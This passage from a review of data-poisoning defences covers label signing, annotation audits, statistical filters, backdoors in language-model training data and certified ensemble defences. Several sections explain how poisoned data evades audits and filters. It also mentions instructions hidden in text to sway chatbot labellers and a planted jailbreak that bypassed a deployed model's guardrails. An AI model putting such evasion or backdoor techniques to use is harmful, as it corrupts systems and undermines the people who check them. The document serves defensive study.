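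An attacker could also change a label after the reviewer has approved it. Raff and colleagues recommend digitally signing each example together with its label, so that any later change is obvious. The attacker would then have to tamper with the examples before labelling or get hired as a labeller, and Raff and colleagues expect repeated labelling to make the second route harder. They consider poisoning unrealistic for most businesses. That may be fair for a company that collects its own data and knows its annotators, but it is less convincing for a security vendor that takes files from strangers.

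### Language models as checkers

Companies increasingly want a language model to do some of the checking, because it can check every label instead of a sample. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam et al., 2026) describes a system built at Uber's data-labelling business that checks annotators' work as they do it and responds in about 2.3 seconds. Gold comparisons, repeated labelling and agreement scores normally find errors after the work is finished, when corrections are expensive.

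The system first uses a language model to break the client's written instructions into separate rules. Ordinary code checks formatting rules, such as the length of a message. A small language model checks simple rules, such as a ban on swearing, and a larger one checks subjective rules, such as a professional tone.

The researchers tested it on artificial conversations, each deliberately breaking one of the 20 rules in a set of instructions. The overall F1 score was 0.749, with 1.000 for formatting rules, 0.864 for simple rules and 0.551 for subjective ones. On subjective rules, the system caught 88% of violations, but only 40% of its warnings were correct. Uber therefore shows the warnings as suggestions that annotators can dismiss.

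During a month of real use, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the errors that RE-AD flagged. Malreddy and colleagues caution that the annotators' growing experience and changes to the interface may have contributed. The figure also excludes errors that RE-AD missed.

RE-AD was built for annotators who want to follow the instructions. A dishonest annotator can dismiss a correct warning and learn from the immediate feedback which wrong answers get through. The rules concern the form and style of a text, so a false "benign" label can satisfy all of them. To catch a false label, the checking model would have to judge the file itself, and it would then be another annotator that makes errors.

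### Annotators who may be programs

Researchers who run studies online often add attention checks, easy questions that someone who reads the instructions will get right. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that researchers designed these checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding, and that language models can follow complex instructions reliably enough to pass simple checks.

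In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested attention checks by building a program that answers surveys on its own. It used OpenAI's o4-mini model and a general prompt of about 500 words. The program gave each simulated respondent an age, income and education, remembered earlier answers, and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

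Westwood's result means that passing an attention check is now poor evidence that a person did the work. But Westwood studied surveys, where the answers are opinions, so the result doesn't show how accurately such a program would label malware or photographs. The study also covers only part of what a fraudster would have to do. Recruitment platforms keep records of accounts over time, and a new account may attract attention even if it answers every question well.

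Human workers can use language models too. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific, a recruitment platform, in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, so this figure doesn't measure how many used a chatbot.

When annotators use chatbots to label, they mainly undermine repeated labelling and agreement scores, which both depend on independent mistakes. If three people each mislabel 2% of items independently, their majority is wrong on about 0.1%, but if all three paste the items into the same chatbot and it mislabels 2%, the majority is wrong on 2%. Their kappa is also close to 1, so the company would probably add all three to its list of trusted annotators. An attacker who hides instructions for the chatbot in a text could change all three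 labels at once.

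## What can statistical audits of a finished dataset detect?

In a statistical audit, a program scores every example in a dataset by how poorly its label or features fit the rest of the data, whereas an expert who spot-checks the dataset sees only a sample. The company then deletes the most suspicious examples or passes them to an expert. The audit needs no gold questions or information about the annotators. It works best on wrong labels in classes that are easy to tell apart, and is much weaker against correctly labelled poison or an attacker who has planned for the audit.

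### Labels that don't fit

The simplest method is nearest-neighbour disagreement. For each example i, the program finds the k examples with the most similar features and calculates the share that carry a different label:

d(i) = (1/k) Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} 1[y_j ≠ y_i]

Here N(i) is the set of neighbours, and the bracket is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. If a file is marked "benign" and 17 of its 20 nearest neighbours are marked "malicious", its score is 0.85. A company might delete every example that scores above 0.5.

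A prototype audit averages the features of the examples under each label, then compares every example with those averages. A photograph labelled "cat" gets a high score if it is much closer to the dog average than to the cat average. Wrong labels distort the averages, so Dey and Islam use a version that drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average and then recalculates the average.

Confident learning uses a model's predictions. The auditor splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on a different four of the parts. Each model then predicts the labels of the part it hasn't seen, because a model that trained on a wrong label may simply have memorised it. For each class c, the auditor calculates a threshold:

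t_c = the average of P(c | x_i) over all examples labelled c,

where P(c | x_i) is the probability that the model gives to class c for example i. Suppose the files labelled "malicious" have an average probability of 0.9 of being malicious. A file labelled "benign" with a probability of 0.95 is then a suspected error. Separate thresholds allow for classes that the models find harder. The method's theory assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the classes involved. That is a fair description of some honest mistakes, but not of an attacker who picks individual examples.

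### Groups that stand out within a class

Other audits look for a group of examples that differs from the rest of its class. To compute spectral signatures, the program takes all the examples with one label, subtracts their average features μ, and finds the direction v in which they vary most. Each example's score is

((f_i − μ) · v)²,

where f_i is its list of features. Suppose 10% of the images labelled "deer" are poisoned, and their features are shifted by a distance Δ from those of the other deer. The shift adds 0.1 × 0.9 × Δ² to the variance in that direction. If ordinary deer have a variance of about 1 in every direction, a shift of 5 adds 2.25 and makes the direction stand out. A shift of 1 adds only 0.09, and the program will probably pick up some harmless difference instead, such as the lighting.

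Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and flags a group as suspicious if it is small or clearly separate. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures. It estimates the normal average and spread of a class with methods that a minority of odd examples can't easily distort, then rescales the features so that ordinary variation is equal in all directions. This makes smaller shifts detectable. SPECTRE then combines evidence from several directions into one score.

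These methods usually take their features from a model trained on the suspect data. They rely on a backdoored model responding to its trigger, which should make the poisoned examples form a group. But FLIP plants a backdoor by changing only labels, so no training image contains the trigger. The model has also learned from the labels that the auditor wants to check.

### The same test on different features

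Dey and Islam measured how much the choice of features affects the neighbour test. They used FLIP to flip 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 so that a model would classify dogs with the trigger as cats. They then ran the test on the same labels with three different sets of features.

The results were compared by AUROC, the probability that an audit gives a randomly chosen poisoned example a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An audit that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

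The neighbour test had an AUROC of 0.546, barely better than chance, when it used features from the poisoned model. The AUROC rose to 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, and to 0.995 with features from the same kind of network as the poisoned model, but trained on the correct labels.

FLIP relabelled 1,416 of the 5,000 training dogs, or about 28%, as cats. To fit those labels, the poisoned model learned features that place the relabelled dogs among the cats. Their neighbours are then labelled "cat" too, so the test finds no disagreement. A network trained without the wrong labels leaves them among other dogs. If they are spread evenly there, about 72% of a relabelled dog's neighbours have a different label from it, compared with only about 28% for a correctly labelled dog.

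Dey and Islam included the network trained on correct labels to rule out another explanation, that networks trained on labels produce features unsuited to this test. It scored 0.995, so such features work very well when the labels are right. This network is not a practical defence, because a company that had the correct labels would not need an audit.

Better features don't help every method, though. On the dog and cat data, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 within the class labelled "cat" when it used the poisoned model's features, and 0.122 when it used DINOv2's. Activation clustering compares each example only with the other members of its class, not with its label. DINOv2 had not learned the trigger, so its features contained no poisoned group for the method to find.

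### What the audit deletes

To see whether the audits made the model safer, Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images and retrained the model. They compared a prototype audit on DINOv2 features with SPECTRE, which FLIP's developers recommend as a defence. The table gives averages over three training runs on 50,000 images.

| Attack | Audit | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
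| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Both audits stopped the truck-to-deer attack, but SPECTRE deleted 20% of the data and the prototype audit only 6%. SPECTRE deleted so much partly because it does not identify which class is poisoned and has to remove a fifth of each. If the defender could specify the poisoned class, SPECTRE would do about as well as the prototype audit on dogs and cats, but a defender would not normally have that information.

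SPECTRE also requires the defender to train a model on the poisoned data before the audit and another afterwards. Dey and Islam report that the total compute, including the final training, is equivalent to two training runs for SPECTRE and 1.08 for the prototype audit.

The prototype audit left an attack success rate of about 24% for dogs to cats, cats to dogs and cars to trucks. Part of that is ordinary confusion, since even a model trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats. Allowing for this, the audit removed about four-fifths of the success the attack had added.

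The researchers could estimate in advance which attacks would escape the neighbour test. For every dog in the training set, they calculated the neighbour score it would have if someone relabelled it "cat". They then counted the dogs that would score 0.5 or less, which an attacker could relabel without the test noticing. There were 265 of these. The same calculation gave 82 images for cat to dog, 72 for car to truck and none for truck to deer. Trucks look so unlike deer that every relabelled truck would stand out.

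The count separated the one attack that disappeared from the three that survived, but it did not predict how much of an attack would survive. The success rates on the three harder pairs were almost identical, although one pair had more than three times as many hidden flips as another. Of the 90 possible pairs in CIFAR-10, 29 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam tested only one of those. The count also requires correct labels, so a company could calculate it only for data it already trusts.

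The experiment used only four pairs of classes from one collection of small images, with one type of network, one working trigger and one poisoning rate. DINOv2 was also well suited to the task. It had been trained on many similar pictures, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using only its features labels 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A company that labels medical scans or malware may have no public network that separates its classes nearly as well, and the researchers didn't test any such data.

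### A better score and a worse model

A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a safer model, although papers commonly rank audits by it. Dey and Islam used each audit to delete 2,728 images from the dog and cat data, then retrained the model. All the audits used DINOv2 features. The table also gives average precision, which measures how much of the poison an audit places near the top of its list.

| Audit | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
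| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Prototype, with outliers dropped | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

Confident learning had a higher AUROC than either prototype audit, but the attack succeeded more than twice as often after a confident learning audit. AUROC is misleading here because it averages over the whole ranking, while the company deletes only the top-ranked images. With 48,500 clean images in the dataset, an AUROC of 0.967 means that about 1,600 of them rank above the average poisoned image. A company that deletes 2,728 images can therefore easily use most of its deletions on clean ones.

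Average precision predicts the outcome better, though not exactly. The neighbour similarity test beat plain neighbour disagreement on both measures but left a slightly worse model, and dropping outliers raised the precision of the prototype audit without making the model safer. These differences may be chance, since they are only a few percentage points and results for the same audit varied by about as much between training runs. The gap between confident learning and the prototype audits is far too large to be chance. Anyone choosing an audit should retrain the model on the data the audit leaves and measure the attack again, which is possible only in a test where they planted the poison themselves.

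### Attackers who know the audit

Poisoning attacks can be designed to get past statistical filters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks designed to evade five filters at once. The filters removed points that lay far from their class average, far from their nearest neighbours or outside the usual pattern of variation, and points that a trained model fitted badly. Older attacks could not get past these filters in the paper's tests. The new attacks, using poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, raised the error rate of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24%. On film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%.

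One of their methods was to put the poisoned points close together. A filter that measures the distance to a point's fifth-nearest neighbour will flag one strange email, but if an attacker sends six copies of it, each copy has five neighbours at a distance of zero. For filters that would still catch a small cluster, the researchers wrote the filters' rules into the attack as constraints and searched for the most harmful points that satisfied them all. To avoid points that the model fits badly, they first chose parameters that would make the model perform poorly, then built poisoned points that fitted those parameters well.

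The attack required knowledge of the training and test data, and it targeted linear models. A person reading the poisoned emails might still have found them odd, and removing exact duplicates would stop the crudest version of the clustering trick. But the attack undermined the assumption that harmful examples have to look unusual. A filter for accidental errors can treat each example separately because those errors are usually unrelated, whereas an attacker can arrange poisoned examples to make one another look normal.

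Dey and Islam found a similar weakness in the prototype audit, which had done best against an attacker who didn't know about it. They gave the attacker the audit's code and allowed flips only to labels that would score below a chosen limit. When the attacker targeted the prototype audit on dogs and cats, that audit caught 1.4% of the flips, while the neighbour-disagreement test caught 58.5%. The neighbour test was also harder to evade directly. At the same limit, the attacker could hide 579 flips from the prototype audit but only five from the neighbour test.

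Using an audit that the attacker didn't expect caught more of the flips but did not make the retrained model measurably safer. Against an attacker who had targeted the prototype audit, an unexpected neighbour test caught 45.0% of the flips, compared with 28.4% for the prototype audit, when each deleted 5% of the data. After retraining, the attack success rates were 22.2% with the neighbour test and 24.2% with the prototype audit, too close to tell apart with three runs each.

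The audit still helped, because staying hidden made the attack much weaker. Deleting data lowered the hidden attack's success rate by only four or five percentage points, so even without deletions it would have succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with about 95% for the unrestricted attack. However, this attacker could only choose which labels to flip, and one who also redesigned the rest of the attack around the audit might do better.

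### Trusted examples that are not clean

Many defences compare the suspect data with examples that someone has verified as clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier defences that need 100 or 1,000 verified examples, and one that by default uses 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

These defences can fail if even a small part of the reference set is poisoned. Han and colleagues cite experiments by Zeng and others in which the performance of five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one detector perform worse than a random baseline.

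Keeping a reference set that clean is difficult. In the same work by Zeng's group, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images with altered features and correct labels. If 1% of a collection is poisoned in this way and reviewers miss 86% of the poisoned images, about 0.86% of the images they approve will be poisoned. A reference set of 100 approved images then has a 58% chance of containing at least one poisoned image, and a set of 1,000 will almost certainly contain several.

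A company can reduce the risk of a poisoned reference set by getting the data from somewhere the attacker can't reach, for example by taking its own photographs. That is harder for a security vendor, which needs recent malware and harmless programs from outside.

Han and colleagues propose using verified poison as well as verified clean examples. Their system, SAGE, measures how closely each training image resembles the examples in each group. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three targeted attacks that used correctly labelled images, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the training data. An expert must already have identified some of the poison correctly for the method to work. That could happen after an incident, but a company with no sign of an attack would have no verified poison to compare its data with.

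### Poisoned fine-tuning examples

Auditing is harder still when the data has no simple labels. In fine-tuning, a language model often learns from pairs of instructions and responses, and a poisoned pair can be an ordinary question with a correct answer. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attacker who contributes such pairs to make the finished model repeat questions submitted by other users.

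In one experiment, researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and tried four filters to remove the poison. Three filters looked for unusual text, and each was run on the instructions, the responses and the two together. The fourth used a language model to judge the quality and safety of each instruction-response pair. Five of the ten tests found no poison.

The best result was an F1 score of 0.378, from a filter that used only the responses. It caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The language model caught 4%, and fewer than 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than picking at random.

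The researchers set the text filters to flag 2% of the data, roughly the true poisoning rate. This gave the filters an advantage, because a real company wouldn't know that rate. Even so, the best filter would probably not have stopped the attack. If it removed 39 of 100 poisoned examples, 61 would remain, and in another experiment 50 were enough to make one model reveal 3.7 times as many of other people's questions almost word for word. This is an estimate, because the researchers did not retrain a model on the filtered data.

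The experiment tested four filters against one attack, and none of the filters looks for the patterns that attack leaves. Someone who knew the attack might write a better filter, but Draganov and colleagues report that their Phantom Transfer attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, even when the defender knew exactly how it worked.

### Filtering a hundred trillion tokens

A filter that works on a few thousand examples may be far too inaccurate for the text used to train a large language model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, as in the experiments by Souly's group, and that each document contains 1,150 tokens.

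If a filter misses a share m of poisoned documents, an attacker who wants 250 to get through must plant about 250/m. A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents misses one in 1,000, so the attacker must plant about 250,000.

| Poison caught | Documents the attacker must plant | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 250 | 0.00000029% |
| 98.4% | 15,625 | 0.000018% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.000029% |
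| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.00029% |

The filter in the last row raises the number of documents an attacker must submit from 250 to 250,000, which could deter someone working alone. A government or a criminal group could still produce that many, particularly with a language model to write them. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't know which documents will pass. An attacker who can test drafts against a copy of the filter needs to submit only 250 that pass.

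A filter can also remove clean text by mistake. Banerjee and Aarne point out that these errors would damage the model's abilities, but do not give a rate for them. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the rate of such errors on collections of images with captions or other text. In 19 tests, its filter, without being given the poisoning rate, removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the tests, the attack's measured effect after training was 1% or less.

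For collections of that kind, losing 5.4% of the clean data may be acceptable. At the same rate, a developer with 100 trillion tokens would discard 5.4 trillion clean ones. If an attacker had planted 15,625 documents, the filter would remove about 300,000 clean tokens for every poisoned token. Because text and captioned images are different kinds of data, these figures illustrate only the scale of the problem, not how well the filter would work on text.

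Nobody could check the deleted documents by hand. If ordinary documents were also 1,150 tokens long, there would be about 87 billion of them, and a filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% would produce 87 million false alarms. One person reviewing 20 an hour, the rate experts manage in software engineering, would need more than 2,000 years of full-time work to check them.

The loss would also be uneven, because rare but harmless examples can have extreme scores too, as Li and colleagues note. A text filter with this weakness might delete much of the data on an unusual dialect or a small technical field, but little on common subjects. Their filter also removed data from collections that contained no poison, and it missed poison designed to evade it.

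### Cats in hats

Some poison is hidden well enough that no filter could find it from the data alone. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in an image classifier's training set and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model then tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats.

Exactly the same images and labels could arise without tampering if many cat owners like to photograph their pets in hats. A program that sees only the dataset has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will either miss the attack or wrongly flag harmless data. Whether the hat is a backdoor or a natural feature depends on how it got there, which the dataset doesn't record.

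Natural features can work as triggers even without poisoning. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make a standard classifier label it "tennis ball". They also cite research in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images of other classes made models more likely to classify them as deer.

Every audit for backdoors has to assume something about the clean data or the attack, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's features. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker could use a larger one, such as a hat. Still others assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't help the model with clean ones, but a correctly labelled image of a cat in a hat can help it recognise cats in clean images.

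Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be how well a model does, on average, on new examples with a certain feature after training on exactly k examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. A trigger should be strong in this sense, because the attacker wants a few examples to have a large effect. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use that feature as a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to single out the weaker one.

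To estimate these strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small models for each experiment, most of them on random halves of CIFAR-10. They tested eight backdoors, some with wrong labels and some with correct ones. Before the audit, the models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. After the researchers deleted the most suspicious 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retrained, the models correctly classified between 83% and 85% of these images in every experiment. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

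The assumption failed at first in one experiment, where 5% of the images were poisoned. The models were trained on half of the dataset, which contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. The researchers could see that something had gone wrong because they knew which images were poisoned, but a company would not know this and would get no warning.

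### Which assumptions are reasonable?

The indistinguishability argument shows that no single audit can work for every dataset and every attack. Useful audits may still be possible for a particular company, because it usually knows something about its data and about the people who might attack it.

It's reasonable to assume that similar everyday photographs should have the same label. Large public networks already recognise dogs and trucks, and their features don't depend on the labels the company wants to check. The results on trucks and deer suggest that an audit can then remove label flipping almost completely, at least when the classes are very different and the attacker hasn't prepared for the audit.

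The assumption that similar examples share a label is riskier for malware. Harmless and malicious programs that use the same code-protection tool may resemble each other more than they resemble other programs of their own kind, so a neighbour test could flag correct labels and miss wrong ones. If an attacker added triggers to harmless programs that were still labelled harmless, there would be no wrong labels for the test to find.

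The assumption that poisoned data looks unusual is the hardest to justify. It may hold for accidental errors and for attackers who copy an old method without adapting it. But the attacks by Koh and colleagues got past filters that relied on this assumption, and Bi-Iocane's poisoned files had ordinary features to begin with.

The strongest-feature assumption could cause false alarms at a security company. A valid digital signature from a large software maker is a very strong sign that a program is harmless, so an audit might flag thousands of signed programs. An analyst would recognise the signature in a minute and ignore the alarm, but would have good reason to investigate if the audit found thousands of unrelated programs sharing a meaningless sequence of bytes. For a dataset of this size, an audit is more useful for finding patterns to investigate than for deleting files automatically.

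The company can also use records of who submitted each file, and when, to distinguish a trigger from a natural feature that looks identical in the dataset. A natural feature, such as a popular programming tool, will usually appear in files from many sources over several years, while a trigger might appear within a few weeks in files from a handful of new accounts. A patient attacker could hide this difference by spreading the submissions over many accounts and months.

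## What protects a model when the poison cannot be found?

A company can limit the damage from a poisoned file without finding it. It can control who changes the data, limit how much of it comes from any one supplier, or train the model so that each example has little influence. These measures treat good and bad examples alike, so an attacker can't get around them just by making the poison look ordinary.

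### Signed labels and separated access

Raff and colleagues recommend signing labels. An analyst's software uses a secret key to compute each signature from the file and its label together. An attacker can then corrupt only new data, so the company can still return to an earlier version.

OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a community of security practitioners, suggests a simpler check. The company stores a hash of each example, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data, and regularly checks that the example still matches its hash. It has to keep the hashes separate from the data, because an intruder who can edit both can make them match.

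A signature shows who attached a label and that nobody has changed it since, but the label may have been wrong from the start. If antivirus engines mislabel disguised malware and the company signs that label, the signature is still valid. Signing therefore protects a finished database against label flipping, but not against label spoofing, a bribed analyst or clean-label poisoning.

Records of origin are more useful once something has gone wrong. If the company catches the bribed analyst, it can find every label she signed. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, which let users get past the model's safety guardrails. A developer who has recorded each document's origin can at least look for everything else from the same repositories.

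Access controls guard against intruders and dishonest employees. In their 2023 article, Cinà and colleagues recommend that only trusted people be able to change or approve training data, and that the company log who handled what. OWASP recommends separate areas for collecting data, preparing it and training on it. Engineers who only need to read the data then can't change it. If a vendor combines its labels with database rules, it should control permission to edit those rules most tightly. Access controls don't stop an attacker who uploads poisoned files to VirusTotal, because uploading them requires no access to the vendor's systems.

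### Limits on each source

A company can also limit how many examples it accepts from each source. If a malware dataset of 80,000 files has a limit of 20 files per account, an attacker needs 40 accounts to add 800 poisoned files. The strongest version of Bi-Iocane uses 100 files per target, which would require five accounts, and the five copies that got TikTok flagged would require only one.

Such a limit makes large attacks more expensive but does little against small ones. It does even less if accounts are free, so a limit per paying customer or verified organisation is safer. The company also loses good data, because an honest partner with 30,000 files can contribute only 20 of them.

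Random selection similarly makes more work for the attacker. Cinà and colleagues suggest collecting data at random times and places. If a company uses a random tenth of the files it receives, an attacker has to submit about 1,000 files to get 100 into the training data.

Waiting before using new labels gives antivirus vendors time to correct their verdicts and allows reports of an attack to come in. It doesn't protect against triggers in harmless programs, because those programs are labelled correctly from the first day. A company that waits 90 days also trains its detector on malware that is three months old, though it can block newer malware with signatures in the meantime.

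Repeated labelling helps most when the sources use different kinds of evidence. In the AndroVenom experiment, engines flagged harmless apps that contained inactive malware. A sandbox would probably have shown the apps behaving normally, so a company that required both sources to agree would have held them back from training. The attacker would then have to fool both. However, the files that cause disagreement are often unusual ones that the detector needs to learn from, and an attacker could provoke disagreement to keep a new malware family out of the training data.

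OWASP also recommends adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poison. This may help against attacks that lower overall accuracy, but extra clean text did little to stop the backdoors in the experiments by Souly's group.

### Training many models on separate data

Poison in the dataset doesn't have to affect the whole model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate shares and trains one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a share based only on that example's content, so adding one example can't change where the others go. The models then vote on each new input, and the ensemble outputs the most common answer.

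An added file changes only one share, so it can change at most one vote. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and n₂ the number for the runner-up. Let t be 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. The answer cannot change if the attacker adds or removes no more than

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

examples, where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 250 models vote on a program, 180 for "malicious" and 70 for "benign". After 54 votes switch, the count is 126 to 124 and the verdict is still "malicious". A 55th switch makes it 125 to 125, which changes the verdict if ties go to "benign". The attacker therefore needs at least 55 poisoned files, whatever their contents or labels. Altering an existing file counts as two changes, because the old version can disappear from one share while the new one appears in another, so the guarantee covers only 27 altered files.

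An attacker with 55 files would still need each one to change the vote of a different model, so many larger attacks would fail too. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so it covers clean-label attacks as well as wrong labels. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors if the trigger doesn't work on models trained without poison.

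The main drawback is lower accuracy. Dividing 80,000 files among 250 models leaves each with only 320 to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They also tested a version that defends against attackers who can change only labels. In that version, the models share features learned from all the images without using their labels, and only the labels are divided up. The table shows how many changes the predictions for at least half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand.

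| Models | Images per model | Images added or removed | Accuracy | Labels flipped | Accuracy, label-only version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 25 | 90.9% |
| 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% | 124 | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | No guarantee for half of the images | 44.5% | 392 | 89.0% |

The network in the FLIP experiments reached 92.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data. The general version is about 22 percentage points less accurate, in exchange for a guarantee against nine added images or four altered ones. Published attacks have used more poisoned images than that. MetaPoison needed about 25 on a network already trained on clean data, and Shafahi's group used 50.

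The label-only version does much better. Its guarantee covers 392 flipped labels, which is more than the 300 that gave FLIP a 55% success rate with the wave pattern, but fewer than the 500 that gave it 87%. The comparison is rough, because Levine and Feizi tested ordinary images, and the models' predictions might agree less on images with a trigger. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker hasn't changed the images, so it doesn't cover clean-label poisoning.

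Easier tasks allow stronger guarantees. On the handwritten digits in MNIST, Levine and Feizi trained 3,000 models that were right 49.5% of the time on average. Together the models were right 93.4% of the time, and for half of the test images, adding or removing up to 509 training images was guaranteed not to change their combined prediction.

Levine and Feizi didn't test their method on malware, but the vote counts give a rough idea of how it would do. The five copies of TikTok could change at most five of 250 votes, while 100 Bi-Iocane files could change 100, enough to overturn a 180-to-70 vote. Rare malware is a problem even without an attack. If a family has 100 files in the dataset, about two-thirds of the 250 models will train on none of them. Those models might still recognise the family by its resemblance to other malware, but if they don't, the majority will misclassify it.

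A company with reliable records of origin could assign files to shares by source instead of by content. Everything from one supplier would then reach only one model, and in the 180-to-70 example an attacker would need 55 sources rather than 55 files. This makes the guarantee much stronger if new sources are hard to create, but it adds no protection if anyone can open an account.

There may be little room to improve on partition aggregation. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient way of learning. Stronger guarantees would then have to come mainly from learning with fewer examples, which the label-only version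 does by learning from unlabelled images first.

### When is the lost accuracy worth it?

Raff and colleagues give a simple way to decide whether a more robust model is worth its lower accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy the company gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, and training costs are ignored, the robust model is better only when

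z < pA.

With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the company should accept a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy in exchange for robustness. The loss on CIFAR-10 was 22 points. By the same reasoning, a robust model with that loss would be worth using only if a successful attack did about 31 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That could well be true of ransomware, but the calculation overstates the robust model's benefit, because its guarantee covers only nine added images.

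### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing limits an attacker's influence by adding random changes to the data. To protect against flipped labels, the company makes many copies of the dataset, flips each label in each copy with a fixed probability, trains a model on every copy, and uses the models' most common answer. A few flips by the attacker hardly change the mixture of random copies, so if the models agree strongly, those flips can't change the combined answer.

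In 2020 Rosenfeld and others found a way to calculate the outcome for linear classifiers without training all these models. Levine and Feizi report that this method guaranteed the predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 label flips, and that partition aggregation later did so against more than twice as many flips.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random label flips with random subsets of the data and noise added to the images. Its guarantees cover attackers who alter both images and labels. When the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens, some predictions were safe even if the attacker could alter up to 3.5% of the training data. But random label flips improved the guarantees only in tasks with two classes, because the label is a model's only source of information about what to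 learn from an example. The method also takes a lot of computation, requiring 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

Much of the benefit depends on limiting how far the attacker can change each image. Rose and Oprea found that, on the full set of ten digits, raising this limit from 1 to 2 removed almost all the advantage over using random subsets alone. Such a guarantee would be hard to apply to malware, because a malware author can add any bytes to a file.

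Partition aggregation guarantees normally assume that a single flipped label can change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gets stronger guarantees from fewer models by calculating how many flips each model can withstand. If ten models vote 8 to 2 and the runner-up wins ties, three votes have to switch to change the result, so the usual guarantee covers two flips. If each of the eight models needs at least 30 flips to change its vote, the attacker needs at least 90, and the guarantee covers 89.

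On CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test images could withstand 219 label flips with ten models and 173 with 1,000 models. Both figures are lower than Levine and Feizi's 392, but the two groups used different models and calculated the median differently. A single model trained on all the data still guaranteed some predictions against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. These calculations are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, so they are approximations for any real network.

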